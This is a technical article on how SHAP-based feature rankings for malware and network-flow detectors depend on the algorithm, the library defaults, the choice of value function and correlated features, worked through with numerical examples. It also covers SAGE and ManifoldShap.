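The notebook *Exact explainers* uses the SHAP library to reproduce the problem. Its 1,000 rows have the same proportions as the ten files, but its function adds 50 for each feature instead of requiring both. Two scikit-learn trees, trained on identical data with different random seeds, make the same predictions but have different roots. For a row with both features, the library gives 32.5 to the feature at the root and 17.5 to the other, so changing the seed reverses the order. Exact marginal SHAP gives each feature 25 for both trees.

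This function is linear, so the formula for linear detectors applies. Each coefficient is 50 and each mean is ½, which makes each SHAP value 50 × (1 − ½) = 25. Correlated features in the same tree are enough to produce the difference, even though the features don't interact.

Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* that marginal and conditional SHAP depend only on the data and the function the model computes. Path-dependent TreeSHAP also depends on how the trees are built, so it lacks what they call implementation invariance, the property that two models with the same outputs get the same explanations.

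Their example has two numerical features, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The output is 2.03 if $X_2$ is negative, 1 if $X_2$ is positive and $X_1$ is negative, and 2 if both are positive. One tree splits on $X_2$ at the root and the other on $X_1$. For the 27% of inputs where the output is 1, their numbers lead to these SHAP values:

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, $X_2$ at the root | −0.490 | −0.250 |
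| Path-dependent, $X_1$ at the root | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |

Training could plausibly produce either tree, because the usual measures for choosing a split rate the two roots almost equally. Filom and colleagues chose the numbers in their example to answer the objection that training picks the best tree and so never produces the alternative.

More training data does not solve the problem. Filom and colleagues prove that a tree's path-dependent SHAP values are built from ratios of the training counts in its regions. More data makes those ratios more accurate, but in general the values still don't approach either marginal or conditional SHAP. They match marginal SHAP when the features are independent, which malware features rarely are.

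When the background data is the training data, the two algorithms can disagree only if a tree combines dependent features, and deeper trees leave more room for disagreement. Sarpong and Commey write that the algorithms give different values whenever features are correlated, which is slightly too strong. If each tree splits on only one feature, the algorithms agree however strongly the features are correlated, because both average over the whole tree in the same way when that feature is unknown.

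A large ensemble can also hide the effect. A forest with one tree that splits on E first and one that splits on S first gives each feature (0.45 + 0.15)/2 = 0.30 for the file with E = S = 1, the same as marginal SHAP. If training puts each feature at the root about equally often, the differences partly cancel. If one feature is slightly better at separating the classes, training may repeatedly put it at the root, where it gets the extra credit each time.

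*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026) applied both algorithms to an XGBoost model in education research and found that both ranked the features in the same order. That result covers one model on one kind of data, and a detector with many overlapping features could behave differently. Running both algorithms on a detector shows whether its ranking depends on which one is used.

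For some models, analysts can get marginal values without choosing a background sample. The CatBoost library builds symmetric trees, in which every split at a given level uses the same feature and threshold. Filom and colleagues derived a formula for such trees that uses only the leaf values and training counts stored in the model, so the whole training set in effect serves as the background data. After a one-time calculation, explaining a file takes $O(T\log L)$ steps for $T$ trees with $L$ leaves each, or about 600 steps for 100 trees with 64 leaves each.

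### What exact values improved on

The 2019 paper mainly argued against older shortcuts. One reports the path an input takes through a tree, but a model with hundreds of trees produces too many paths to read. Another, an unpublished method by Saabas, follows the path and credits each change in the average output to the feature the tree has just split on.

For the file with E = S = 1 and the tree with E at the root, the average output rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after the split on E, then to 1 after the split on S. The Saabas method therefore attributes 0.4 to E and 0.2 to S. Path-dependent TreeSHAP averages these values with those from the reverse order, in which S comes first and gets 0.1, and E gets 0.5.

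Because the Saabas method uses only one order, a feature's credit depends on its depth in the tree. Suppose a tree outputs 1 if three independent features are all present and 0 otherwise, and each feature occurs in half of the files. For a file with all three, the average output along the path is 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so the Saabas values from the root down are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. TreeSHAP gives each feature about 0.29 because all three play the same role. Lundberg and colleagues consider this bias in the Saabas values particularly troubling because training tends to put the most useful features near the root, where they lose credit.

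The Saabas method also lacks consistency, one of the three properties of SHAP values. Suppose that E and S in the earlier two-feature detector are instead independent, and each occurs in half of the files. If the tree splits on E first, the Saabas value of S is 0.5 for a file with both. If the model then outputs an extra 0.1 whenever S = 1, and the new tree splits on S first, the average output for the same file rises from 0.3 at the root to 0.6 after the split on S and 1.1 after the split on E. The Saabas value of S therefore falls to 0.3, although S now matters more, while its SHAP value rises from 0.375 to 0.425.

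The same flaw affects *gain*, a common global score for tree models. Gain scores each feature by how much its splits reduce training error, again in the single order that the tree uses. Lundberg and colleagues also compared TreeSHAP with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's column and measures how much the model's error grows. They report that permutation importance can miss effects involving many features at once, while averaged SHAP values detect them.

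General methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling don't rely on a single feature order, but they are slow and their results vary between runs. For a kidney disease model with 333 features, researchers calculated that reliable estimates would take almost two days of processor time. TreeSHAP has no sampling error, and it did best overall in a benchmark with 21 measures of explanation quality. In 12 simple scenarios, Shapley-based explanations always matched how people divided credit among the features, while the Saabas method did not.

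This is a good reason to average over all orders, but it does not determine which value function to average. Lundberg and colleagues show that when features are independent and must all be present, TreeSHAP divides credit equally among them. In the ten-file example the features are correlated, and the path-dependent algorithm divides the credit unequally. Over the ten files, the mean absolute Saabas values are 0.40 for E and 0.16 for S, compared with 0.325 and 0.205 for path-dependent TreeSHAP, so averaging over orders reduces the gap but does not eliminate it.

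The consistency guarantee doesn't rule this out either. It is defined by comparing two models' value functions, and under the path-dependent rule, rearranging a tree changes the value function even if no prediction changes.

The SHAP library still includes the Saabas method, which runs instead of TreeSHAP when `approximate=True` is set. According to the documentation, it puts too much weight on splits lower in the tree. Correlated features can reverse this bias, as in the ten-file example.

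### Which algorithm the SHAP library runs

In the library's `TreeExplainer` class, the `feature_perturbation` option selects the algorithm. The value `"interventional"` gives marginal SHAP, and `"tree_path_dependent"` gives the path-dependent version. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025 according to SHAP's release notes, the default has been `"auto"`, which uses the interventional algorithm if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent one if not.

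Two short commands can therefore produce different rankings for the same detector:

- `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` runs path-dependent TreeSHAP.
- `shap.TreeExplainer(model, background)` runs interventional TreeSHAP.

Neither command names an algorithm, so an analyst who adds or removes the background data, perhaps to save time, also changes the value function without any warning. Adding the data can also change the starting point from the average stored in the trees to the average output over the background data.

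SHAP switched algorithms this way before the `"auto"` setting existed. In an earlier version of its documentation, `"interventional"` is the listed default, but the library uses the path-dependent algorithm when there is no background data. A user who saw only the listed default and passed no data would have gotten path-dependent values. According to the current documentation, a future version will raise an error if a user requests the interventional algorithm without background data.

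Switching the output from log-odds to probabilities can also change the algorithm. Suppose an analyst explains an XGBoost detector's log-odds without background data and then sets `model_output="probability"`. That option works only with the interventional algorithm, so the analyst must supply background data, and the new ranking is based on a different scale and a different value function.

Other libraries have different rules. shapiq uses the path-dependent algorithm by default, even if the user supplies a reference dataset, and runs the interventional one only on request. If the user requests the interventional algorithm without a dataset, shapiq raises an error. The same model and background data can therefore produce marginal SHAP values in one library and path-dependent values in another, so "we used TreeSHAP" is not enough information for someone else to reproduce a ranking.

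## What averaging over files or flows keeps and hides

A global ranking reduces a large table of SHAP values to one positive number per feature, whichever algorithm computed the values. For 10,000 files and the 2,568 features of an EMBER2024 detector, nearly 26 million signed values become 2,568 bars in a chart. A long bar can mean a moderate effect on most files or a very large effect on a few. Lundberg and colleagues describe this as conflating an effect's magnitude with its prevalence.

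### How a family's main feature sinks

The mean absolute SHAP of a feature is also a weighted average of its scores within groups of inputs:

$$I_i = \sum_g \pi_g\, I_{i,g}$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the share of the explained set in group $g$, and $I_{i,g}$ is the feature's mean absolute SHAP within that group. The shares depend on who assembled the explained set, so the feature ranking can change while the detector stays the same.

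Take an invented linear flow detector with three yes/no features. Long DNS queries have a coefficient of 4 and occur in 2.5% of the background flows. A high packet rate has a coefficient of 2.5 and occurs in 20%, and an unusual port has a coefficient of 0.6 and occurs in half. From the formula for linear detectors, the SHAP values are 3.9 or −0.1 for long queries, 2 or −0.5 for packet rate, and 0.3 or −0.3 for the port. Suppose that only DNS tunnelling, which smuggles data out inside DNS queries, produces long queries, and only floods produce high packet rates. The model and background data stay fixed, half of the explained flows are benign, and tunnelling becomes rarer among the attacks:

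| Share of tunnelling in the explained set | 25% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of floods | 25% | 40% | 49% |
| Long DNS queries | **1.05** | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| High packet rate | 0.88 | **1.10** | **1.24** |
| Unusual port | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Rank of long DNS queries | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Long queries drop from first place to last in the importance ranking, behind a port feature that never moves a score more than 0.3 from the average. They still add 3.9 to the log-odds of every tunnelling flow, and the detector would miss most of those flows without them.

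### Maximum, class means and interactions

One alternative is to rank features by their largest absolute SHAP value. SHAP's documentation suggests this for finding rare effects of high magnitude, and the beeswarm plot can sort its rows that way. In the example, long queries then rank first, with 3.9 in all three columns. However, a single odd file can determine a feature's rank, and adding more files can raise the score but never lower it.

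An analyst who knows the labels can average the SHAP values separately for benign flows, floods and tunnelling. These class means are steadier than a mean over all flows. Long queries score 3.9 on tunnelling flows however rare those flows are, although a mean over only a few flows may be unreliable in real data. Within a class, the analyst can also usefully average the signed values, which shows whether the feature usually pushes that class towards "malicious" or "benign".

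Without family labels, an analyst can look for subgroups in the SHAP values. Lundberg and colleagues clustered people by their SHAP values instead of their raw health measurements. SHAP values share one unit, so a feature measured in large numbers doesn't dominate the clustering. Features the model ignores also have little influence. The clusters contained people with similar risks of death for similar reasons. The same method could separate malware a detector flags for its packed sections from malware it flags for its imports.

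Interactions between features are hard to recover from a bar plot of mean absolute SHAP values. Suppose a file may name Microsoft as its publisher and may carry a Microsoft signature, and all four combinations are equally common. Detector A subtracts 1 from the log-odds that the file is malicious for each feature present. Detector B adds 2 if exactly one is present, because such a file looks forged. Every SHAP value is 0.5 or −0.5 in both detectors, so their bar plots are identical. But adding a Microsoft signature always lowers A's output by 1, while it lowers B's by 2 if the file names Microsoft as its publisher and raises it by 2 if it doesn't.

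SHAP interaction values tell these detectors apart. They split each SHAP value into a main effect and a share of the feature's interaction with every other feature. With two features, the shares are

$$\Phi_{12}=\Phi_{21}=\tfrac12\bigl[v_x(\{1,2\})-v_x(\{1\})-v_x(\{2\})+v_x(\emptyset)\bigr]$$

and the main effect of feature 1 is $\phi_1-\Phi_{12}$. For detector A the bracket is always zero, so there are only main effects. For a file on which B's features disagree, it is 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Each feature's share is therefore 0.5, its entire SHAP value, and both main effects are zero.

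In the kidney disease model, Lundberg and colleagues found that a high white blood cell count raised the predicted risk more when blood urea nitrogen was also high. They estimated that calculating the interaction values for that dataset with general sampling methods would take over three years of processor time, which the tree algorithm avoids. The results are still hard to read, because an EMBER2024 detector has about 3.3 million pairs of features. In practice, an analyst would look at a few features that already seem important.

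### Log-odds and probabilities can rank features differently

The average also depends on the scale of the output. For example, suppose a logistic-regression detector has an intercept of −1 and two independent features. High entropy has a coefficient of 2 and occurs in half of the files. A blocklisted web address has a coefficient of 8 and occurs in 8%.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
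|---|---|---|
| neither | −1 | 26.9% |
| entropy | 1 | 73.1% |
| address | 7 | 99.91% |
| both | 9 | 99.99% |

When the same files are used as the background and the explained set, the mean absolute SHAP on the log-odds scale is 1.00 for entropy and 1.18 for the address. On the probability scale, the order reverses, with 0.21 for entropy and 0.07 for the address. The address raises the log-odds by 8, but much of that increase comes where the probability is already close to 100%, while entropy moves many files through the middle of the probability range.

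The probability scale can also hide changes that decide whether an alert fires. A detector that alerts only above 99.9% probability has a log-odds threshold of about 6.9. A feature that raises a file's log-odds from 5 to 8 moves it across that threshold but raises its probability by only 0.6 percentage points. A team with a strict threshold therefore has a reason to prefer the log-odds ranking.

### SAGE: credit for reducing error

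Neither ranking shows whether the detector's predictions are right, because the calculation never uses the labels. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, introduced a score that does. SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) applies the Shapley formula to a different value function, the reduction in the model's average loss:

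$$v_f(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\emptyset,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

$Y$ is the true label and $f_S$ is the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, so $f_\emptyset$ is its overall average prediction. The loss $\ell$ measures the error, and a common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct class. The SAGE values of all features add up to the difference between the loss of always predicting $f_\emptyset$ and the loss of the full model.

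Covert and colleagues show that a SAGE value is also the average of a feature's SHAP values for the loss on individual inputs. Because this average keeps the signs, a feature that reduces the loss on some files and increases it by the same total on others scores zero, and one that increases the loss more than it reduces it scores below zero. Mean absolute SHAP would give both features a positive score.

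For the entropy and address detector, SAGE with log loss gives 0.098 to entropy and 0.056 to the address if the predicted probabilities match the true rates. Entropy ranks first, as on the probability scale, but by a smaller margin. The scores answer different questions:

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | How far does the feature move the output on average? |
| Maximum absolute SHAP | What is the largest effect it has on any one input? |
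| Mean SHAP within a class | How does it move the scores of this class or attack family? |
| SHAP interaction values | How much of its effect depends on another feature? |
| SAGE | How much does it reduce the model's error? |

SAGE is still an average over a dataset, so a feature that helps detect one rare family can rank low here too. SAGE also needs recent labels. In *iSAGE*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2023) name intrusion detection as an application where data arrive as a changing stream. They show that ordinary SAGE can give wrong scores when the data or the model changes, and propose a version that updates its estimates with each new observation.

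Importance scores also depend on the value function. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional rule but compute it in practice with the marginal rule. Under the conditional rule, SAGE, like conditional SHAP, can credit a feature only because it is correlated with a useful one. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) simulated an outcome that depended on only one of two features whose correlation was 0.6, and SAGE gave importance to both.

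Covert and colleagues found that explaining the loss on every input and averaging the results took 100 to 10,000 times as many model evaluations as computing SAGE directly. For tree ensembles, *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties in high-dimensional data* (2021) proposes sub-SAGE, which considers fewer groups of features so that the estimate needs no further approximation.

Loss explanations can also help a team monitor a deployed model. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to predict the length of hospital procedures, then simulated three years of use, swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through. The overall error did not reveal the fault, but the loss SHAP values for one room's feature changed visibly when the swap began. A sensor update that swapped two columns in a flow table could cause a similar fault in a detector.

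### Features that move scores without improving them

A feature that carries no information can still change a model's output without improving it. Suppose a detector's only feature is a coin flip recorded for each file, and half of the files are malicious whichever way the coin lands. Because of chance patterns in the training data, the model outputs a log-odds of 0.5 for heads and −0.5 for tails, so the coin's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.5. On new files, the detector's log loss is 0.724, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% every time, so the coin's SAGE value is −0.031.

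Averaging the loss explanations from SHAP's tree explainer would give zero for the coin instead. SHAP's *Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model* shows that the starting point of these explanations depends on the input's label. It is the average loss over the background rows for that label, whereas SAGE starts from the loss of the average prediction. The signs are also reversed, so a positive loss SHAP value means that the feature increased the loss, while a positive SAGE value means that it reduced the loss.

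Overfitting produces such features in real models. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, trained forests of 400 trees on 120 rows of random data. One feature was continuous and the others had 2, 4, 10 or 20 categories. None was related to the outcome, yet mean absolute SHAP was higher for features with many distinct values. When Loecher made the outcome depend weakly on the two-category feature, the bias still distorted the ranking. A feature with many values gives a tree more places to split, so the tree is more likely to find a split that fits the training labels by chance. Compile timestamps and file sizes have many more values than a flag for one string, which has only two.

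Loecher also trained a forest on *Titanic* passenger data that included each passenger's ID number. For one passenger, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value in the survival prediction. Shuffling the IDs before training hardly changed the spread of their SHAP values, which is strong evidence that the IDs held no real information.

To expose uninformative features, Loecher splits the data in half, trains a forest on each half, and uses both forests to explain the same half, which only one of them was trained on. In a simulation with 240 rows, the two sets of SHAP values agreed closely for the informative feature, with an $R^2$ of 0.91, but $R^2$ was at most 0.05 for the four uninformative ones. Loecher then shrinks each feature's values according to how well the two sets agree, which moves the values of uninformative features towards zero.

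More data may not remove the problem completely. In a simulation with 5,000 rows, *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection* (2021) found that SHAP applied to XGBoost identified the most important of six features but did not show that three were unrelated to the target.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a SHAP value depends on a few training examples. The method keeps the tree's splits fixed and calculates how much each leaf's output could change if a small number of unlabelled examples were added. If a leaf holds three training files, two of them malicious, one more file could change its output from 67% to anything between 50% and 75%. With 200 malicious files out of 300, the range is only 66.4% to 66.8%. The leaf ranges are used to calculate a range for each SHAP value, and a wide range is a sign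 that a feature's score may rest on very few files. The paper also uses these ranges to reduce the importance of uninformative features.

### Zero importance on every real input

Overfitting gives a useless feature a high score, but the opposite error is also possible. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) prove in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* that a model can depend on a feature whose marginal SHAP value is exactly zero on every real input.

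Their main example has two features, and all real inputs lie on a ring in the plane. The function clearly varies with feature 1 around the ring, but feature 1's SHAP value is zero everywhere on it. Many of the feature combinations that marginal SHAP evaluates fall in the hole or outside the ring. The team used an optimisation program to choose the function's outputs at these points so that feature 1's SHAP values on the ring cancel to zero.

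A smaller ring with four points shows the arithmetic. Let duration and packet size each be below (−1), at (0) or above (1) their typical values. Real flows occur only in the four bold cells, each equally often, and the numbers are the detector's outputs:

| | Packet size −1 | Packet size 0 | Packet size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration −1** | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| **Duration 0** | **0** | 0 | **0** |
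| **Duration 1** | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

For every real flow, the output is duration with its sign reversed, so an analyst could compute it without knowing the packet size.

Now explain the real flow with duration 1 and packet size 0. The average output is 0. If only duration is known, packet size comes from the background, where it is −1, 0 and 1 in 25%, 50% and 25% of flows. The average is then 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 3 = 1. If only packet size is known, the average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0. The SHAP values are

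$$\phi_{\text{duration}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(-1-0)\bigr]=0$$

$$\phi_{\text{size}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(-1-1)\bigr]=-1$$

Revealing duration first raises the output by 1, because the average includes the two corner cells with output 3. Revealing it second lowers the output by 1, so the two changes cancel. The same happens for the other real flows. Duration therefore gets a mean absolute SHAP value of 0 and packet size gets 0.5, which is the wrong order for real traffic.

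The corner cells cause this. No real flow reaches them, so training data do not directly constrain a model's output there. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed their functions deliberately and do not show that ordinary training produces them. But they cite earlier work that used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair, so a vendor could in principle use it to hide a detector's dependence on a feature.

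### The extended support and the shuffling remedy

The cancellation fails once the explained set includes the unreal combinations. For example, duration has a SHAP value of 2 for a flow with duration 1 and packet size 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the *extended support* as all combinations of the values that the features take individually, which in the example is all nine cells. Their first theorem states that a feature's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model's output there never depends on that feature.

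The proof splits the Shapley formula into two averages, one over the terms where feature $i$ is known and one over those where it is unknown. The second average cannot depend on feature $i$. If the SHAP value is always zero, the two averages are equal, so the first cannot depend on it either. The team then shows that the operation turning the model into the first average is reversible, and that reversing it cannot introduce a dependence on feature $i$. The model therefore doesn't depend on the feature.

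A second theorem covers small scores. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are $d$ features, and feature $i$ has a mean absolute SHAP of at most $\varepsilon$ on the extended distribution, where every feature varies independently. Then some function $g$ that ignores feature $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X^*)-g(X^*))^2\bigr] < d^2\varepsilon$$

where $X^*$ is a random input from that distribution.

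An analyst can approximate the extended distribution by shuffling each column of the data table separately, which keeps each feature's values but removes the dependence between features. The analyst then uses the shuffled table as both the background data and the explained set, and averages the absolute SHAP values as usual. In the nine-cell example, duration and packet size then each score 0.5.

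The team proves a similar result for KernelSHAP, a general method that estimates SHAP values by regression. The result holds even if KernelSHAP's estimates differ from the true SHAP values, but the bound has an extra term for sampling error. The theorems do not cover path-dependent TreeSHAP, so an analyst with a tree detector needs to pass the shuffled table as background data.

### Dropping low-ranked telemetry

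Collecting and storing telemetry (the logs and measurements that sensors record) costs money, so security teams have a practical reason to drop features, but a low rank is weak grounds for dropping one. The feature may be a rare but decisive indicator, as in the linear example, or it may matter only for a family that is scarce in the explained set. As the ring example shows, the model may use a feature even if its score on real data is zero.

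The shuffled score is a better test, but the guarantee for small scores is too loose for most detectors. A mean squared difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is uninformative unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^2$. On the probability scale, this requires a mean absolute SHAP value below 0.00016 for 80 flow features and below 0.00000015 for 2,568 file features. A score of exactly zero is easier to use, but if it is zero because no tree splits on the feature, the model's structure already shows that the feature is unused.

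The bound also measures error on shuffled rows. In the nine-cell example, half of the shuffled flows have feature combinations that occur in real traffic. With hundreds of dependent features, that share can be tiny, so the average error on shuffled rows may be small even when errors on real files are large. Errors can also add up when a team drops many features at once.

The theorem also doesn't apply to retrained models. It shows that some function without the feature comes close to the current detector, but training on the remaining columns may produce a different function. The retrained detector could be less accurate, or more accurate if the dropped feature was mostly noise. A high shuffled score doesn't prove that the feature is necessary either, since a retrained detector might get the same information from another column.

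Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves write that better methods exist for eliminating features. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object in general to keeping the top-ranked features, because doing so gives no control over how often the selection is wrong. They propose scoring a feature zero exactly when it adds no information about the label beyond what all the other features provide.

Retraining without a feature tests the decision to stop collecting it more directly, but testing features one at a time can mislead. Covert and colleagues point out that if two useful features are perfectly correlated, removing either one alone does no harm, so both look unimportant. A team that then drops both loses the information they carried. It is safer to retrain without all the columns the team plans to stop collecting, and to compare detection rates for each attack family at the same false-positive rate.

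## Correlated features: how credit is shared, moved or invented

When two columns carry the same signal, each can get half the credit for either of two reasons. The detector may rely on both columns equally, or it may use only one while the SHAP calculation gives part of that column's credit to the other. Either way, a weaker feature without a duplicate can move to the top of the ranking, but the ranking describes how the detector works only in the first case.

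### Two ways to halve a score

An invented linear detector has two independent yes/no features, each present in half of the files. High entropy has a coefficient of 2, and a missing signature has a coefficient of 1.2. The formula for linear detectors gives them mean absolute SHAP values of 1.0 and 0.6.

Now someone adds an exact copy of the entropy column and retrains the detector. Many logistic-regression tools penalise the sum of the squared coefficients. A single coefficient of 2 adds 4 to that sum, while two coefficients of 1 add only 2 and give the same predictions, so training splits the weight equally between the two columns. Each entropy column scores 0.5, and the missing signature ranks first with 0.6, although the detector's output is the same for every file.

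Other learners divide the weight differently. A Lasso penalty is the same however the weight is divided between the copies, so training may keep only one. In a tree, both columns improve a split equally, so the choice depends on how the software breaks ties or which columns it happens to sample.

Suppose instead that nobody retrains the detector. It keeps its coefficient of 2 on the original column and ignores the copy. The scores are then:

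| Detector | SHAP version | Entropy | Copy | Missing signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, ignores the copy | marginal | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Unchanged, ignores the copy | conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Retrained, uses both | marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Retrained, uses both | conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Conditional SHAP gives the two detectors the same attributions because it depends only on their outputs for inputs that occur in the data, and those outputs are identical. Marginal SHAP also evaluates the detectors on rows where the two entropy columns differ, so it shows which columns each detector uses.

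### Credit for an unused feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an even smaller example. A model has two yes/no inputs, but its output is simply the first one, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half of the time. For an input where both are 1, the value functions are:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
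|---|---|---|
| none | ½ | ½ |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | ½ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The second feature's SHAP value is therefore

$$\phi_2^{\text{cond}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\bigr]=\tfrac14,\qquad \phi_2^{\text{marg}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\bigr]=0$$

The first feature gets ¼ under the conditional rule and ½ under the marginal rule. When both inputs are 0, only the signs change. A conditional ranking would show the two features tied, although the model never uses the second.

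A nonzero score for $x_2$ doesn't break the missingness property, because learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and so changes the conditional value function. But most users would want a feature that the model ignores to score zero.

### The case for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal rule is right in principle. They distinguish a real object's features from the numbers a program receives as input. In malware detection, for example, the entropy of a file's section is a feature of the file, while the detector receives an entry for it in an input row. An analyst can overwrite that entry without changing the file. Because the row alone determines the output, the effect of setting some entries is the average output with those entries fixed and the others drawn from their usual distribution, which is what the marginal rule computes. The argument doesn't require knowing what causes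 high entropy in real files.

Janzing and colleagues therefore think that the marginal rule, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation, is correct, and that attempts to estimate the conditional version more accurately are misguided.

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) shows that, with two features, conditional SHAP is the average of two causal accounts, one in which the first feature influences the second and one in which the second influences the first. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and is fundamentally flawed. This objection is serious if someone reads the values as effects, but weaker if they read them as a measure of how much each feature reveals about the score, because correlated features do reveal something about each other.

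### The case for conditional SHAP

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* makes the opposing case. Aas and colleagues want the value function to approximate the model's output for a given input when only some of its features are known, and the conditional average does this with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that assuming that features are independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model.

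Marginal SHAP also evaluates the model on inputs that cannot exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a table whose third column is the product of the first two. When SHAP keeps the first two values from one row and takes the third from another, the third almost never equals the product of the first two.

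Flow tables often contain columns that depend on one another, such as duration, packet count and packet rate. Suppose a flow lasts 10 seconds and contains 100 packets, so its packet rate is 10 per second. Marginal SHAP may combine its duration and packet count with a rate of 5,000 per second from a background flow. The detector still gives an output for that row, although its training data contained nothing similar. Kumar and colleagues object that these outputs affect the explanation even though they may have nothing to do with what the model learned from real data.

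Rozenfeld replies that such problems are practical, caused by sparse data and models that extrapolate badly, and that analysts can often fix them at least partly. But collecting more data will never yield a flow whose packet rate contradicts its packet count and duration. In the nine-cell example, including combinations that no real flow has was enough to give duration a score of zero, although duration determined the output for every real flow.

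### What the conditional rule costs

Conditional SHAP avoids unrealistic rows but requires a model of how the features depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues point out that an exact calculation needs $2^d$ different distributions for $d$ features. For 80 flow features, that is about $10^{24}$ distributions.

Using only the rows that match the known values doesn't solve this. In a malware table, a compile timestamp may occur in only one file. Matching on that timestamp leaves only that file's score, so the timestamp gets credit even if the detector ignores it. Chen and colleagues list several ways to smooth over such gaps, including Gaussian distributions and neural networks trained to fill in missing values. Each adds its own assumptions, and a wrong assumption can change the ranking even when the detector stays the same.

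The conditional rule also makes the ranking depend on which columns the analyst includes. Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy can change the score of a feature that the copy has nothing to do with. Take a detector that outputs 1 if A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, where A and B are independent and each occurs in half of the files. For a file with both, each gets 0.375. Now add C, an exact copy of B that the detector ignores. The conditional values become

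$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(0.25)+\tfrac23(0.5)=0.417,\qquad \phi_B=\phi_C=\tfrac13(0.25)+\tfrac16(0.5)=0.167$$

A gains credit because it is now more likely to come after B or its copy, C, in the random order, when it adds more to the output. B and C together get 0.333, which is less than B had alone, so adding up the copies' values doesn't fully restore B's original score.

Giving credit to unused features can still be useful. A model may reconstruct a sensitive attribute that its designers removed by using other columns, and Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional SHAP to detect this. A security team could use the same approach to check whether a detector's scores reflect which laboratory supplied each file, although a simple correlation between laboratory and score may reveal this with much less work.

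Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two rules a catch-22. Chen and colleagues don't consider it a critical flaw, because each rule suits a different purpose. Even a team that chooses marginal SHAP to explain a deployed detector should check whether the result depends on unrealistic inputs.

### Restricting SHAP to realistic inputs

A compromise is to draw unknown features as marginal SHAP does, but discard the unrealistic rows. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, call their version ManifoldShap. If $Z$ is the set of realistic inputs, and the marginal rule supplies the unknown features, the value function is

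$$v_x^{\text{man}}(S)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf{1}\{(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\}\bigr]}{\Pr\bigl[(x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\bigr]}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a realistic row and 0 otherwise, so the formula averages the model's output over only the realistic rows. In practice, a second classifier has to estimate which rows are realistic.

One test of ManifoldShap used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that relied only on the first. Marginal SHAP gave the first feature more credit on all 500 test inputs. ManifoldShap gave the unused second feature more credit on 4% of them, and conditional SHAP did so on more than 30%. A second version of the model was identical within a region estimated to hold 99.9% of the data but used the second feature outside it. For this version, marginal SHAP ranked the second feature higher on more than half of the inputs,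 compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap.

In another test, the team built classifiers that used only race on realistic inputs and two unrelated columns on other inputs. They had made those columns correlate with race. On both crime datasets, marginal and conditional SHAP ranked one of the unrelated columns first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most people and never ranked an unrelated column first.

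ManifoldShap's benefit depends on the data. In the nine-cell example, restricting the calculation to the four combinations that occur gives duration a score of 0.5 and packet size 0, which is the right order for real traffic. But in Janzing and colleagues' example, the two features agree in every realistic input, so the unused feature gets ¼, the same as under the conditional rule. Taufiq and colleagues describe a trade-off in which enlarging the region brings the values closer to marginal SHAP but protects them less against the model's strange behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

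### Four lemmas about malware features

In September 2026, Mohseni and colleagues applied these arguments to Windows malware detection. They proved four lemmas, one about marginal SHAP and three about conditional SHAP.

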